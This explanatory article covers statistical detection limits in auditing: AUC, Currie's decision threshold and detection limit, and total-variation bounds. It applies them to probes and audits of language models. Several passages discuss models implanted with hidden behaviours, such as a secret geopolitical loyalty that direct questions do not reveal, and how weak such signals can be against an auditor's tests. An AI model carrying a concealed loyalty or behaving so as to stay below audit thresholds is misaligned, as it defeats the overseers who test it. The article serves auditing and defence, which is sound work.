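# Detectability thresholds in auditing: when a test cannot do better than chance

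## Tests, probes and what "chance" means

Detectability is whether a test can tell a weak signal from no signal. Every test has a limit below which its results look the same whether or not the signal is there, so an examiner who relies on them does no better than chance. Radar researchers did much of the early work on this problem, because noise in a receiver can look like the echo of a distant aircraft, and psychologists adapted the theory to human perception in the 1950s. The same limit now matters to people who audit AI systems. An audit examines a model or dataset to decide whether a stated property is present, such as a social bias, a trace of tampered training data, or a hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models, including a secret geopolitical loyalty that direct questions do not bring out. When an audit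 returns a chance-level result, the property may be missing, or the audit may have been too weak to find it.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) imagine an auditor who must certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. She runs sentences through the model, records its internal numbers for each one, and trains a small classifier to predict from those numbers which gender the sentence is about. She scores the classifier by AUC, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence names a group, the AUC is 1.0. On a realistic collection, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic group, the same kind of classifier on the same model reaches 0.70. On a smaller sample of a hundred sentences, where mentions are even rarer, it reaches 0.55.

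The matched pairs suggest that the model is full of gender information, the realistic collection suggests a moderate amount, and the small sample suggests none. The model was the same in all three tests; only the number of sentences and how many of them mentioned gender changed. Hai and Li conclude that no such figure belongs to the model alone, and they derive a formula that predicts it from the model's internal geometry, the share of sentences that carry a signal, and the sample size. Their measurements closely match this account. They tested six openly available models on gender, race, religion and age. Matched pairs gave an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations, while mixtures in which 30% of the sentences carried a marker gave between 0.67 and 0.73.

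### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that Hai and Li tested, has 768 of them per token at each layer. Activations vary with what the text is about, although no engineer assigned them meanings, and a researcher can use that variation.

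A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used linear probes on image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many points at once without changing the network. For a question with two possible answers, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Training adjusts the weights until sentences of one class tend to score high and sentences of the other class low. Hai and Li first averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so that each sentence had one list of numbers and received one score.

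A probe has hundreds of adjustable weights, so it can fit chance patterns in a small training set. In Hai and Li's mixed collections, the probes scored close to 1 on their training sentences at every sample size, but far lower on new ones. Only scores on held-out sentences, which the researcher keeps out of training, provide evidence about the model. A good held-out score shows that the activations contain information about gender. As Hai and Li point out, this is evidence about the model's representations and does not show whether anyone is harmed.

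Probes also need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the use of probes in the company's Gemini models, where they help detect requests for assistance with cyberattacks.

### False alarms, misses and AUC

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the property is absent and that the test's output is therefore unrelated to it. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the probe's scores are unrelated to the gender labels on the sentences. A null result is an outcome that does not reject this assumption.

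Suppose an auditor examines 200 models, 100 with a hidden behaviour and 100 without. She reports the behaviour in 80 of the models that have it and in 5 of those that do not, so her false-alarm rate is 5%. Her power, the probability of reporting a behaviour that is present, is 80%. Her miss rate, the share of models with the behaviour that she overlooked, is 20%. A second auditor who reports the behaviour in 5 models from each group has the same false-alarm rate, but his reports are worthless because he makes them equally often whether or not the behaviour is present. His test performs at chance, meaning that its power is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

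Chance is 50% accuracy only when the two classes are the same size, though people often assume it is 50% in other cases too. If 90 sentences in 100 concern men, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time without using the text. *RadSight* (2026), a study of models that interpret radiology images, includes a model trained on mostly negative cases. It got 96% of the negative cases right but only 30% of the positive ones. In a clinic where one patient in ten had the disease, those rates would give an accuracy of about 90%, which a model could match by calling everyone healthy.

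AUC avoids the problem because it compares items in pairs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, showed that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Take three sentences about women, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four about men, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They form twelve pairs of one woman and one man. The sentence about a woman scores higher in ten of the twelve, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Now copy each sentence about a man ten times. There are 120 pairs, of which 100 come out in the right order, and the AUC is still 0.83. The accuracy of answering "man" every time, meanwhile, has risen from 57% to 93%. (A tie counts as half a correct pair, which is why a classifier that gives every item the same score has an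 AUC of exactly 0.5.)

AUC also does not depend on the threshold that separates a yes from a no. In *RadSight*, retraining the radiology model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases changed its accuracy on positive cases by 51 percentage points for the median disease, but its average AUC only went from 0.797 to 0.790. The model ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well before and after retraining, which mostly shifted the threshold for a yes.

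*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) defends AUC but records the complaint that it ignores how common the positive class is. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that this can matter because the curve behind AUC counts false alarms as a share of all negatives, and a small share of a very large group is still a lot of false alarms. If 10 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, and a probe catches 9 of them while raising false alarms on 1% of the rest, its AUC can be excellent even though only 9 of the roughly 109 prompts it flags are harmful. This is a serious objection for anyone who has to act on each alarm, but much less so for an auditor who wants to know whether the scores carry any information about the property.

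### Labelling one item and judging a batch

Those two users of a probe have different tasks, so a result that is useless to one may be good enough for the other.

The Gemini probes classify each prompt individually. If a prompt's score exceeds a set threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing with its answer. A miss lets an attacker through, while a false alarm obstructs someone doing legitimate security work, whose prompts look much like an attacker's. To avoid both errors, the probe has to give the two classes clearly different scores. Where the scores overlap, the probe alone is not enough, and Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors by passing the prompts with uncertain scores, about 8% of the total, to a full language model.

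The auditor is testing whether scores and labels are related across a whole batch of sentences. She doesn't need to know the gender in any particular one, so many weak pieces of evidence can add up. A probe that has learned nothing seldom has an AUC of exactly 0.5. By the standard calculation that Hai and Li use, its AUC on a hundred held-out sentences, half from each class, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. Such a probe would score 0.55 or higher about one time in five, so the auditor's third result is not evidence that the probe has learned anything. On ten thousand sentences, the standard deviation falls to about 0.006. An AUC of 0.55 would then be more than eight standard deviations above chance, and she could be practically certain that the activations contain gender information.

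With either sample, though, the probe puts 45% of pairs in the wrong order, so it is too unreliable to label single sentences. More data makes the result for the batch more certain but doesn't make the individual scores more reliable. A claim that a property is "undetectable" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the task is to detect the property across a batch or to label single sentences.

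### Three causes of a chance-level result

The simplest explanation for a chance-level result is that there is no signal. Hai and Li created this situation by randomly labeling sentences that name no demographic group and training several kinds of classifier to predict the labels. None of the 72 tests detected a signal. The AUC still differed from 0.5 by as much as 0.069, more than the auditor's 0.55 does.

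Alternatively, a signal may exist that the test cannot detect. The separation between the classes (the distance between their average scores, in units of the spread within a class) may be too small. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which measures how little they overlap, limits how well any test can do. The signal may also be too rare, because only a small share of the items (the signal fraction) carries it, or the sample may be too small. Finally, the signal may be in a form that the test cannot use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same picture as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, a linear probe can fail on information that the activations contain if a weighted sum cannot extract it.

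*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a clinical trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the margin the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. By the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments has about the same chance, so this trial's power was no higher than its false-alarm rate. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

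Altman and Bland's other main example is clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant benefit on their own, but the 24 trials combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the benefit because most of the trials were too small to show it.

The remaining possibility is a fault in the test. *%diag_test*, a description of software for evaluating medical tests, notes that an AUC of 0.5 can come from a test that assigns classes at random or one that gives everybody the same answer. A programming error can make a probe do either, for instance by shuffling the labels or feeding in the same activations for every sentence. Other faults are harder to spot. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a few harmful lines.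 Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average did better, so the averaging probes had missed a detectable signal.

A faulty analysis can also produce false alarms. Hai and Li split each dataset in five different ways, and an earlier version of their analysis treated the five results as independent evidence. On pure noise, this raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 22 and 37%.

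The auditor could not tell from the 0.55 alone which of these causes was at work. The matched pairs serve as a positive control, a case known to have the property, and her perfect score on them shows that her method works and that the model's activations encode gender words. The 0.55 is therefore probably due to rare mentions and a small sample. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in an unfamiliar model often has no such case, and must work out by other means what her test could have found.

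## The decision threshold and the detection limit are different numbers

Chemists who measure faint radioactivity met this problem long before AI auditors did. A radiation counter registers some counts even when the sample contains nothing radioactive, because of cosmic rays and other background radiation. The chemist has to decide how high a reading must be before she reports radioactivity. She also wants to know how radioactive a sample must be for her to detect it reliably. Chemists used to call the answer to either question the "detection limit", and they had no agreed way of calculating it.

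In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, applied eight published definitions of the detection limit to the same measurement, a ten-minute count with a background of 20 counts per minute. The largest limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a retrospective by the bureau's successor, NIST.

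Currie's solution was to define two quantities. His critical level is the reading above which the chemist reports a detection, which makes it a decision threshold. His detection limit is the true signal that will push the reading over that threshold with a stated probability. The threshold therefore applies to readings, and the detection limit applies to what is really in the sample. (He also defined a determination limit, roughly three times higher again, at which the chemist can measure the amount to within about 10%.)

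### A background of 100 counts

Suppose a blank, a sample with no added radioactivity, gives 100 counts on average. Radioactive decay is random, so repeated counts vary, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the average, or 10 counts. The chemist counts one blank and one sample for the same length of time and subtracts the blank's count from the sample's. Both counts vary, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(100 + 100), or about 14.1.

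If the sample is not radioactive, the difference averages zero. A normally distributed difference exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the decision threshold at 1.645 × 14.1, or 23.3 counts. This calculation does not use the miss rate.

The detection limit depends on both error rates. With a miss rate of 5%, the true signal has to be strong enough for 95% of the differences to exceed 23.3. In general,

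decision threshold = z(a) × σ₀

detection limit = decision threshold + z(b) × σ₁

where a is the false-alarm rate, b is the miss rate, and z(a) is the number of standard deviations that a normal distribution exceeds with probability a. The spread of the difference is σ₀ when there is no signal and σ₁ when the signal is at the detection limit. The second is slightly larger, because the extra counts from a radioactive sample are random too. A sample with a true signal of 49 counts gives 149 on average, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(149 + 100), or 15.8. Adding 1.645 × 15.8 to the threshold gives a detection limit of about 49 counts. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter of a manual for radiation laboratories, has a shortcut for 5% error rates: double the threshold and add 2.71.

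These figures are for a paired reading, in which the chemist measures the background only once. If she already knows its average from many earlier counts, only the sample reading varies, so the threshold falls to 16.4 counts and the detection limit to 35.6. Textbooks give constants for both cases (2.33 and 1.645 standard deviations of the background for the threshold), and a reader who uses the wrong one will be off by a factor of about 1.4.

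With much smaller backgrounds, the formulas can fail badly. The EPA gives the example of a background that averages 0.693 counts, so that half of all blanks give no counts. If a blank gives zero, the usual formula puts the threshold at zero, and any count from the sample is treated as a detection. This produces a false detection in a quarter of paired readings on samples with no radioactivity, even if the chemist intended a false-alarm rate of 5%.

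### Why "not detected" does not mean "below the threshold"

Suppose the true signal in the paired reading with 100 background counts is exactly 23.3 counts, the same as the decision threshold. The measured differences scatter evenly around 23.3, so half fall below the threshold and the chemist misses the signal half the time. In *Lower Limit of Detection*, a 1984 manual for the US nuclear regulator, Currie pointed out that anyone who uses one number as both threshold and detection limit accepts a miss rate of 50%.

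True signals above the threshold can also go undetected. A true signal of 30 counts is missed about 33% of the time, and one of 40 counts about 14% of the time. "Not detected" means that the reading was below 23.3. The true signal may be well above that, and Currie stresses that such a reading is consistent with a range of true values, not just zero.

The reverse mistake is to compare a reading with the detection limit. A difference of 30 counts is a detection because it is above the threshold of 23.3, even though it is below the detection limit of 49. A chemist who required a reading of 49 would be using 49 as her threshold. Her false-alarm rate would fall to about 1 in 4,000, but she would miss half of the samples with a true signal of 49, instead of the 5% she expected to miss. EPA advises laboratories never to make this comparison and never to report a result as "less than" the detection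 limit. They should report the measured value and its uncertainty, even if the value is negative. Replacing low readings with zeros biases any later average and discards weak evidence that could have added up across many samples.

The names are still confusing. In US chemical testing, the "method detection limit" has served as a decision threshold, despite its name. DoD EDQW's *Detection and Quantitation Fact Sheet* (2026), which covers environmental testing for the US military, lists a "detection limit" and a "limit of detection" as separate figures, and laboratories normally have to report both. The "detection limit" is the decision threshold, and the "limit of detection" is what Currie called the detection limit.

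### The threshold and limit for an AUC

An auditor can calculate the same two numbers for a probe. Her reading is the probe's AUC on the held-out sentences, and the true signal is the AUC it would have on an unlimited supply of similar sentences. To set a threshold, she needs to know how much the measured AUC varies around 0.5 when there is no signal.

She can work this out without knowing anything about the model. Rank the sentences by score. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, every arrangement of the labels along the ranking is equally likely, and the AUC depends only on the arrangement. With two sentences about women and two about men, there are six arrangements, which give AUCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.32. For n₊ sentences of one class and n₋ of the other, with no tied scores, the standard deviation is

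σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

which gives the same 0.32 for the four sentences. When the classes are the same size and n is the total number of sentences, it is close to 1/√(3n).

Hai and Li use this result to state that an audit can succeed only if the true AUC exceeds 0.5 by at least (z(a) + z(b)) × σ₀. This condition ignores the change in spread when a signal is present, which matters little for an AUC near 0.5. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, a common choice in experiments, z(a) is 1.645 and z(b) is 0.84, so the smallest detectable excess over 0.5 is about 2.49/√(3n).

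| Held-out items (n) | Null standard deviation | Decision threshold (measured AUC) | Smallest detectable excess over 0.5 | Detection limit (true AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.595 | 0.144 | 0.644 |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0.555 | 0.083 | 0.583 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.530 | 0.045 | 0.545 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.509 | 0.014 | 0.514 |

The auditor's AUC of 0.55 from a hundred sentences was below her threshold of 0.595. If the true AUC was 0.55, she had only about a 22% chance of detecting it. To detect it with 80% power, she would need about 820 sentences. Halving the smallest detectable excess over chance takes four times as much data, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

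The table assumes classes of equal size. The AUC does not depend on how common each class is, but its spread does. If only 10 of the 100 sentences are about women, the null standard deviation rises from 0.058 to 0.097 and the detection limit from 0.644 to 0.74. The auditor then needs more sentences about women. Adding sentences about men would barely help, because even an unlimited number of them would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.091.

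The formula also assumes that the probe is already trained and is tested on new sentences. Cross-validation, which uses the same sentences for training in some rounds and testing in others, widens the null distribution.

Enough data can make any signal detectable only if chance is the sole source of error, as in the table. Currie suggested that radiation laboratories also allow for a systematic error of 5% in the background. At 100 background counts, this adds 5 counts to a threshold of 23. At 10,000, it adds 500 to a threshold of 233, so most of the threshold comes from an error that longer counting cannot reduce. An auditor with ten thousand sentences has a similar problem if all her sentences about women come from one source and all those about men from another. A larger sample makes her more certain that the probe can separate the two groups, but not that it does so by gender.

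### Minimum detectable effect

In experiments that compare two conditions, the equivalent of the detection limit is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the study would find with a stated power. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports it for a series of experiments on AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling external tools such as databases. Sometimes a tool returns a wrong answer in the expected format, such as a negative price, and the agent takes it as fact. The researchers built a monitor that detects many of these answers and attaches a warning and a list of alternative tools. In their main test, with four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

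They then ran control studies to find out which parts of the warning mattered. Each study had between 50 and 114 pairs of runs, with the same task under two conditions. In one, agents completed 40 of 114 tasks when the warning described the specific fault and 43 when it was a general caution. In another, which used tasks without faults, agents completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor.

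These results do not establish that the details of the warning are irrelevant or that the monitor does no harm when nothing is wrong, and Panthi and Abdelfattah warn against reading them as proof that the conditions are equivalent. They simulated each study 10,000 times for each of a range of possible effects. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, the minimum detectable effects were between 17 and 23 percentage points. The monitor's entire benefit in the main test was about 17 points, so a control study could easily have missed an effect nearly as large as the one it was meant to explain.

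In one comparison of the same size, adding the list of alternative tools to a general warning raised completion by a statistically significant 11.4 points, although the minimum detectable effect for 114 pairs was about 18 points. These figures are consistent because a measured difference, like the chemist's reading of 30 counts, has to be compared with the decision threshold rather than the minimum detectable effect. But if the true effect is also about 11 points, a repeat of the study could easily miss it.

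### Error rates are a policy choice

The 5% error rate in these calculations is a convention. EPA uses it as the default for both false alarms and misses, but allows a laboratory's client to choose other rates. If the chemist with 100 background counts and a paired reading chose 1% for both, her threshold would rise from 23 to 33 counts and her detection limit from 49 to 71, with the same sample and counter.

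An auditor can also trade one kind of error for the other. With a thousand held-out sentences, 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the decision threshold is an AUC of 0.530 and the detection limit is 0.545. If she accepts 20% false alarms in return for 5% misses, the detection limit stays at 0.545 but the decision threshold falls to 0.515. That may be sensible if a false alarm leads to a few days of further investigation and a miss means releasing a model with a secret loyalty. Currie notes that one could in principle choose the threshold that minimizes the average harm from errors, but this requires knowing how harmful each error is and how likely the signal was to be present before the test. Chemists seldom know either, so he preferred to fix the error rates directly. Auditors of AI models usually lack this information too.

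A detection limit therefore depends on the auditor's choice of error rates as well as on the model. Two auditors who examine the same model with the same probe and sentences can correctly report different limits if they chose different error rates. A limit reported without its error rates is as hard to interpret as the eight that Currie compared in 1968.

The number of tests also matters. When Currie visited laboratories that served nuclear plants, he found that very few people had considered what happens to a 5% false-alarm rate when one analysis involves many decisions. If an auditor runs independent tests for 20 behaviours, none of them present, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at about 5%, she has to cut the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.25%. With a thousand sentences per test and 80% power, this raises the detection limit for each behaviour from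 0.545 to 0.567. She would need more than twice as many sentences per test to bring the limit back to 0.545.

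## How the separation between two classes limits every test

The detection limits in the previous section apply to particular tests, such as a single count or an AUC. A better test might detect a weaker signal, but when two distributions overlap, some observations could have come from either. The amount of overlap determines the lowest error rate any test can achieve.

### The lowest error any test can reach

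Suppose a probe's scores fall into low, middle and high bands. Sentences about men score low 50% of the time, middle 30% and high 20%. Sentences about women score low 20% of the time, middle 30% and high 50%. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a class, draws a sentence from it, and tells the auditor only the band. The auditor knows all six percentages and has to name the class.

Any test she uses must give an answer for each band. Sentences about men that score low make up 25% of all draws (half of 50%), and sentences about women that score low make up 10%. If she answers "man" for the low band, she is wrong in 10% of all draws, and if she answers "woman" she is wrong in 25%, so her lowest possible error from this band is 10%. The high band also adds at least 10%, and the middle band adds 15% whichever answer she gives. Her lowest possible total error is therefore 35%. Choosing at random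 within a band cannot reduce this, because the error would be an average of the two figures for that band.

If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an outcome x in the two classes, the same reasoning gives

lowest error = ½ × the sum over all x of the smaller of p(x) and q(x)

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. That event, A, consists of every outcome for which q is larger than p. Here it is the high band, with 50% against 20%, so TV is 0.3. Inside A the smaller probability is p, and outside A it is q, so the sum equals P(A) + 1 − Q(A), or 1 − TV. Therefore

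lowest error = (1 − TV) / 2

which again gives 35%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same formula for continuous data, with an integral in place of the sum.

The best rule picks the class that makes the observation more probable. Statisticians call this a likelihood-ratio test, because it depends only on q(x)/p(x), which is 0.4, 1 and 2.5 for the three bands. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the ratio also gives the best test when one kind of error matters more than the other. A test that reports a detection when the ratio is above a cutoff has at least as much power as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

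To illustrate their result, suppose the auditor wants to detect sentences about women and can accept 30% false alarms. If she reports only the middle band, she reaches the 30% limit and detects 30% of the sentences about women. If she reports the high band instead, she gets 20% false alarms and detects 50%. She can then also report a randomly chosen third of the middle band, which adds the remaining 10% false alarms and raises her power to 60%. The ratio is the power that each outcome adds per unit of false alarms, so she should start with the highest ratio and work down.

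It also follows from the definition of TV that no test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV. With a TV of 0.08 and 5% false alarms, power is at most 13%. If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero, so every test has the same power as its false-alarm rate and an error of 50%. This holds for a neural network of any size, because identical distributions of inputs lead to identical distributions of answers. (The 50% assumes equally common classes.)

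### Two bell curves

Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. Measured in units of that spread, the class averages are 0 and s, where s is the separation. The likelihood ratio for a score x is e^(sx − s²/2), which rises with x, so the best test is a threshold on the score. When the classes are equally common, the best threshold is s/2, halfway between the averages, where the ratio is 1.

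Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal value falls less than z standard deviations above its average. A score from the lower class falls below s/2 with probability Φ(s/2), and by symmetry a score from the upper class falls above it with the same probability. Hence

best accuracy = Φ(s/2)

For the AUC, take one score from each class and subtract the lower-class score from the upper-class one. The difference averages s, and its standard deviation is √2 because both scores vary. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

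best AUC = Φ(s/√2)

Hai and Li prove that no classifier of any kind can exceed this AUC if both classes are normal with the same spread.

| Separation (s) | TV | Best accuracy on one item | Best AUC | Items from one class needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.556 | 271 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.599 | 0.638 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 11 |
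| 2 | 0.683 | 0.841 | 0.921 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 2 |

At a separation of 0.2, the best possible test labels a single item correctly 54% of the time and has an AUC of 0.556, so an auditor who measures that AUC cannot improve on it with a better classifier. A perfect AUC gives almost no information about how large the separation is. For the matched pairs, on which every probe had an AUC of 1.000, Hai and Li estimate separations of roughly 8 to 40. Even at 8, the best possible AUC differs from 1 by less than one in ten million.

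The formulas also apply to a whole list of activations, where small differences can add up. If each of GPT-2 Small's 768 activations had a separation of 0.2 and their noise were independent, the combined separation would be 0.2 × √768, or about 5.5, enough for an accuracy above 99%. Real activations are correlated, and Hai and Li's measure of separation, the Mahalanobis distance, takes that into account. A probe can reach the limit only if it gives each activation exactly the right weight, and a real probe has to learn those weights from limited data.

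### Evidence from a batch

An auditor can do much better if she knows that many items come from the same class. Suppose she collects 100 responses from one model that may have a secret loyalty. She scores each response, and a loyalty would raise the average score by 0.2 standard deviations. If she judged from a single response, she would be wrong 46% of the time.

The likelihood ratio for the whole batch is the product of the ratios for the individual responses, and for bell curves this product depends only on the sum of the scores. The loyalty raises the sum by 100 × 0.2, or 20. The standard deviation of the sum is √100, or 10, because high and low scores partly cancel. The separation between the sums is therefore 20/10, or 2, and the error falls to 1 − Φ(1), about 16%. In general, n items with separation s give the same error as one item with separation s√n.

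This assumes that the responses are independent, since a hundred copies of one response provide no more evidence than the original. It also assumes that the loyalty shifts every response. If it shifts only a few, evidence builds up more slowly.

### Is there a minimum separation?

When the two classes follow bell curves, any separation above zero can in principle be detected with enough responses. Hai and Li's statement that below their detection threshold "no audit can distinguish probe output from chance" is therefore wrong for bell curves if taken literally. With a separation of 0.001, the best test is right 50.02% of the time on a single response, 51% with about 2,500 responses, and 95% with about 10.8 million. An audit that large may be impractical, and a slight systematic error would ruin it, but the overlap between the distributions does not rule it out.

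A minimum appears once the auditor fixes her sample size and error rates. For the batch of responses, a test with false-alarm rate a and miss rate b exists only if

s ≥ (z(a) + z(b)) / √n

where z has the same meaning as in the previous section. With 100 responses, 5% false alarms and 80% power, the smallest detectable separation is about 0.25. With 10,000 responses it is 0.025.

The best test's power falls gradually as the separation drops below 0.25. With 100 responses and a 5% false-alarm rate, its power is 80% at a separation of 0.25, 64% at 0.2, 26% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. A loyalty with a separation of 0.2 is below the auditor's limit, yet her test is still about 13 times as likely to report it when it is present as when it is absent, which is far better than chance. Below their threshold, Hai and Li's theorem rules out a test that achieves both the chosen false-alarm rate and the chosen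 power. Strictly speaking, a test "cannot beat chance" only if its power equals its false-alarm rate, and this is true of every test only when the data have the same distribution with and without the property.

Data can have the same distribution even when the models that produced them differ. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model does anything that a mixture of other models could not reproduce. She has records of how all the models responded, but every recorded input comes from a region where they behave identically. The records would look the same whether or not the model behaves differently outside that region, so even an unlimited number would not help. She would have to query the models on other inputs.

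Detecting a weak signal can also take far more data than the bell-curve formula suggests. Suppose the loyalty raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, and the auditor cannot tell which are which. The average stays the same, and the variance rises from 1 to 1.04. A test based on the variance needs about 14,000 responses to get both error rates down to 5%, compared with 271 when all the scores move in the same direction.

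Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*, analyse many problems of this kind, including electron microscopy of molecules, where each noisy image shows the molecule from an unknown direction. They expand the likelihood ratio in powers of the signal strength β and find the lowest power, r, at which the data distinguish all the candidate answers. Recovering the answer takes at least on the order of 1/β^(2r) samples. Halving the signal multiplies this number by 4 if r is 1, and by 64 if r is 3. At zero signal, every candidate gives the same distribution of data, so recovery is impossible.

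### Le Cam's two-point method

An auditor rarely faces just two known distributions. A hidden behaviour could take many forms, and she may want to estimate its size as well as detect it. Lucien Le Cam's two-point method extends the error formula to such problems. It starts from two possible situations that call for different answers but produce similar data. A procedure that was reliable in every situation could also tell these two apart. No test can do that with an error below (1 − TV)/2, so every procedure has at least that error in some situation.

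Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, a lecture at Stanford, gives a version for any kind of loss. If every possible answer has losses of at least Δ when added up over the two situations, then the average loss in the worse of the two is at least

(Δ/2) × (1 − TV)

Suppose the auditor uses 100 responses to estimate how far a loyalty shifts the scores, and the shift is either 0 or 0.2. The distances from any estimate to these two values add up to at least 0.2, so Δ is 0.2. The TV for the whole batch is 0.68, so every estimator has an average error of at least 0.03 for one of the two shifts. Averaging the scores gives an error of about 0.08, so the bound is loose, as is common with this method.

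Han calls the choice of the two situations the key difficulty. If they are too similar, confusing them causes little error, and if they are too different, they are easy to distinguish from the data. In this example, the bound drops to about 0.005 with shifts of 0 and 0.01, and is almost zero with shifts of 0 and 1. A weak bound may therefore only reflect a poor choice of pair.

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) applies a related argument to a medical audit, using mixtures of situations instead of single ones. A model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days, and the auditor asks whether adding age and race to its inputs makes the model more accurate for all four combinations of age group and race. The test data cover 13,337 patients. If the improvement she wants to detect is 0.2 percentage points, every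 test has a worst-case error of at least 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second version, where the model predicts length of stay, the largest apparent benefit was in one measure of how well the model's predictions can be explained, and the bound for that measure was again above 40%. For accuracy, the apparent benefit was much smaller, but the bound was below 5% because the values varied less from patient to patient. A low bound leaves room for a good test but does not guarantee that one exists.

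### How TV grows with the number of items

These bounds need the TV for the whole sample, which is often hard to calculate exactly. Srivastava proves a simple limit. One can draw pairs of items, one from each distribution, in such a way that the two items in a pair are identical with probability 1 − TV. If n independent pairs all match, which happens with probability (1 − TV)^n, the two samples are the same and every test gives the same answer to both. It follows that

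1 − TV for n items ≥ (1 − TV for one item)^n

For some distributions this limit is exact. Suppose a model with the loyalty uses a tell-tale phrase in 8% of its responses and a model without it never does. The TV for one response is 0.08, the same as for two bell curves with a separation of 0.2. After 10 responses the best test has an error of 22% for the phrase and 38% for the bell curves. After 100 the errors are about 0.01% and 16%. The TV for one response therefore does not determine how quickly the error falls as an auditor collects more responses.

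*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. It gives each outcome a score of (p − q)/(p + q), which is near zero if both classes produce the outcome about equally often, and 1 or −1 if only one class can produce it. Up to a constant factor, the TV for n items is the average of the square root of the sum of the squared scores, capped at 1. With weak bell curves, typical scores are all small, so the TV grows with √n. With the tell-tale phrase, the sum is usually near zero but jumps to at least 1 when the phrase appears, and the probability that it appears initially grows in proportion to n. Every other case lies between these two rates, again up to constants. To double her advantage, an auditor who is barely above chance needs about four times as much data with the bell curves and about twice as much with the phrase.

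Many proofs avoid TV for large samples by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the data come from one of the two distributions. For independent items it simply adds up, and a large TV requires a large divergence. You uses it to bound the work of an active auditor, who chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. She has to decide whether a model's average response is 0 or γ, and each answer comes with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. If her false-alarm rate is a and her miss rate is b, then

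number of queries ≥ (2σ² / γ²) × ln[1 / (2(a + b))]

With an effect of 0.2σ and both error rates at 5%, the bound gives a minimum of 81 queries. The best test actually needs 271, as the table shows, so this bound is loose too. It is also uninformative when the error rates add up to 50% or more, because it is then zero or negative.

Choosing queries adaptively does not help here, because every query returns the same average plus fresh noise. In a real audit, some prompts may bring out a hidden behaviour more strongly than others. A prompt that doubled the effect would cut the number of queries needed from 271 to 68, so an active audit is useful in large part because it can find such prompts.

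### Why more computation cannot add information

An auditor cannot get past the limit by processing her data more cleverly, because no transformation of the data, random or not, can increase the TV between two distributions (the data-processing inequality). Transforming the data and then applying a test is itself a test on the original data, so the original data must allow a test at least as good as any test on the transformed data.

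Processing can leave TV unchanged or reduce it. If she merges the low and middle bands from the first example, the high band still has 20% of the sentences about men and 50% of those about women, so TV stays at 0.3. If she merges the low and high bands instead, the combined band has 70% of both classes' sentences, and she can no longer tell the classes apart.
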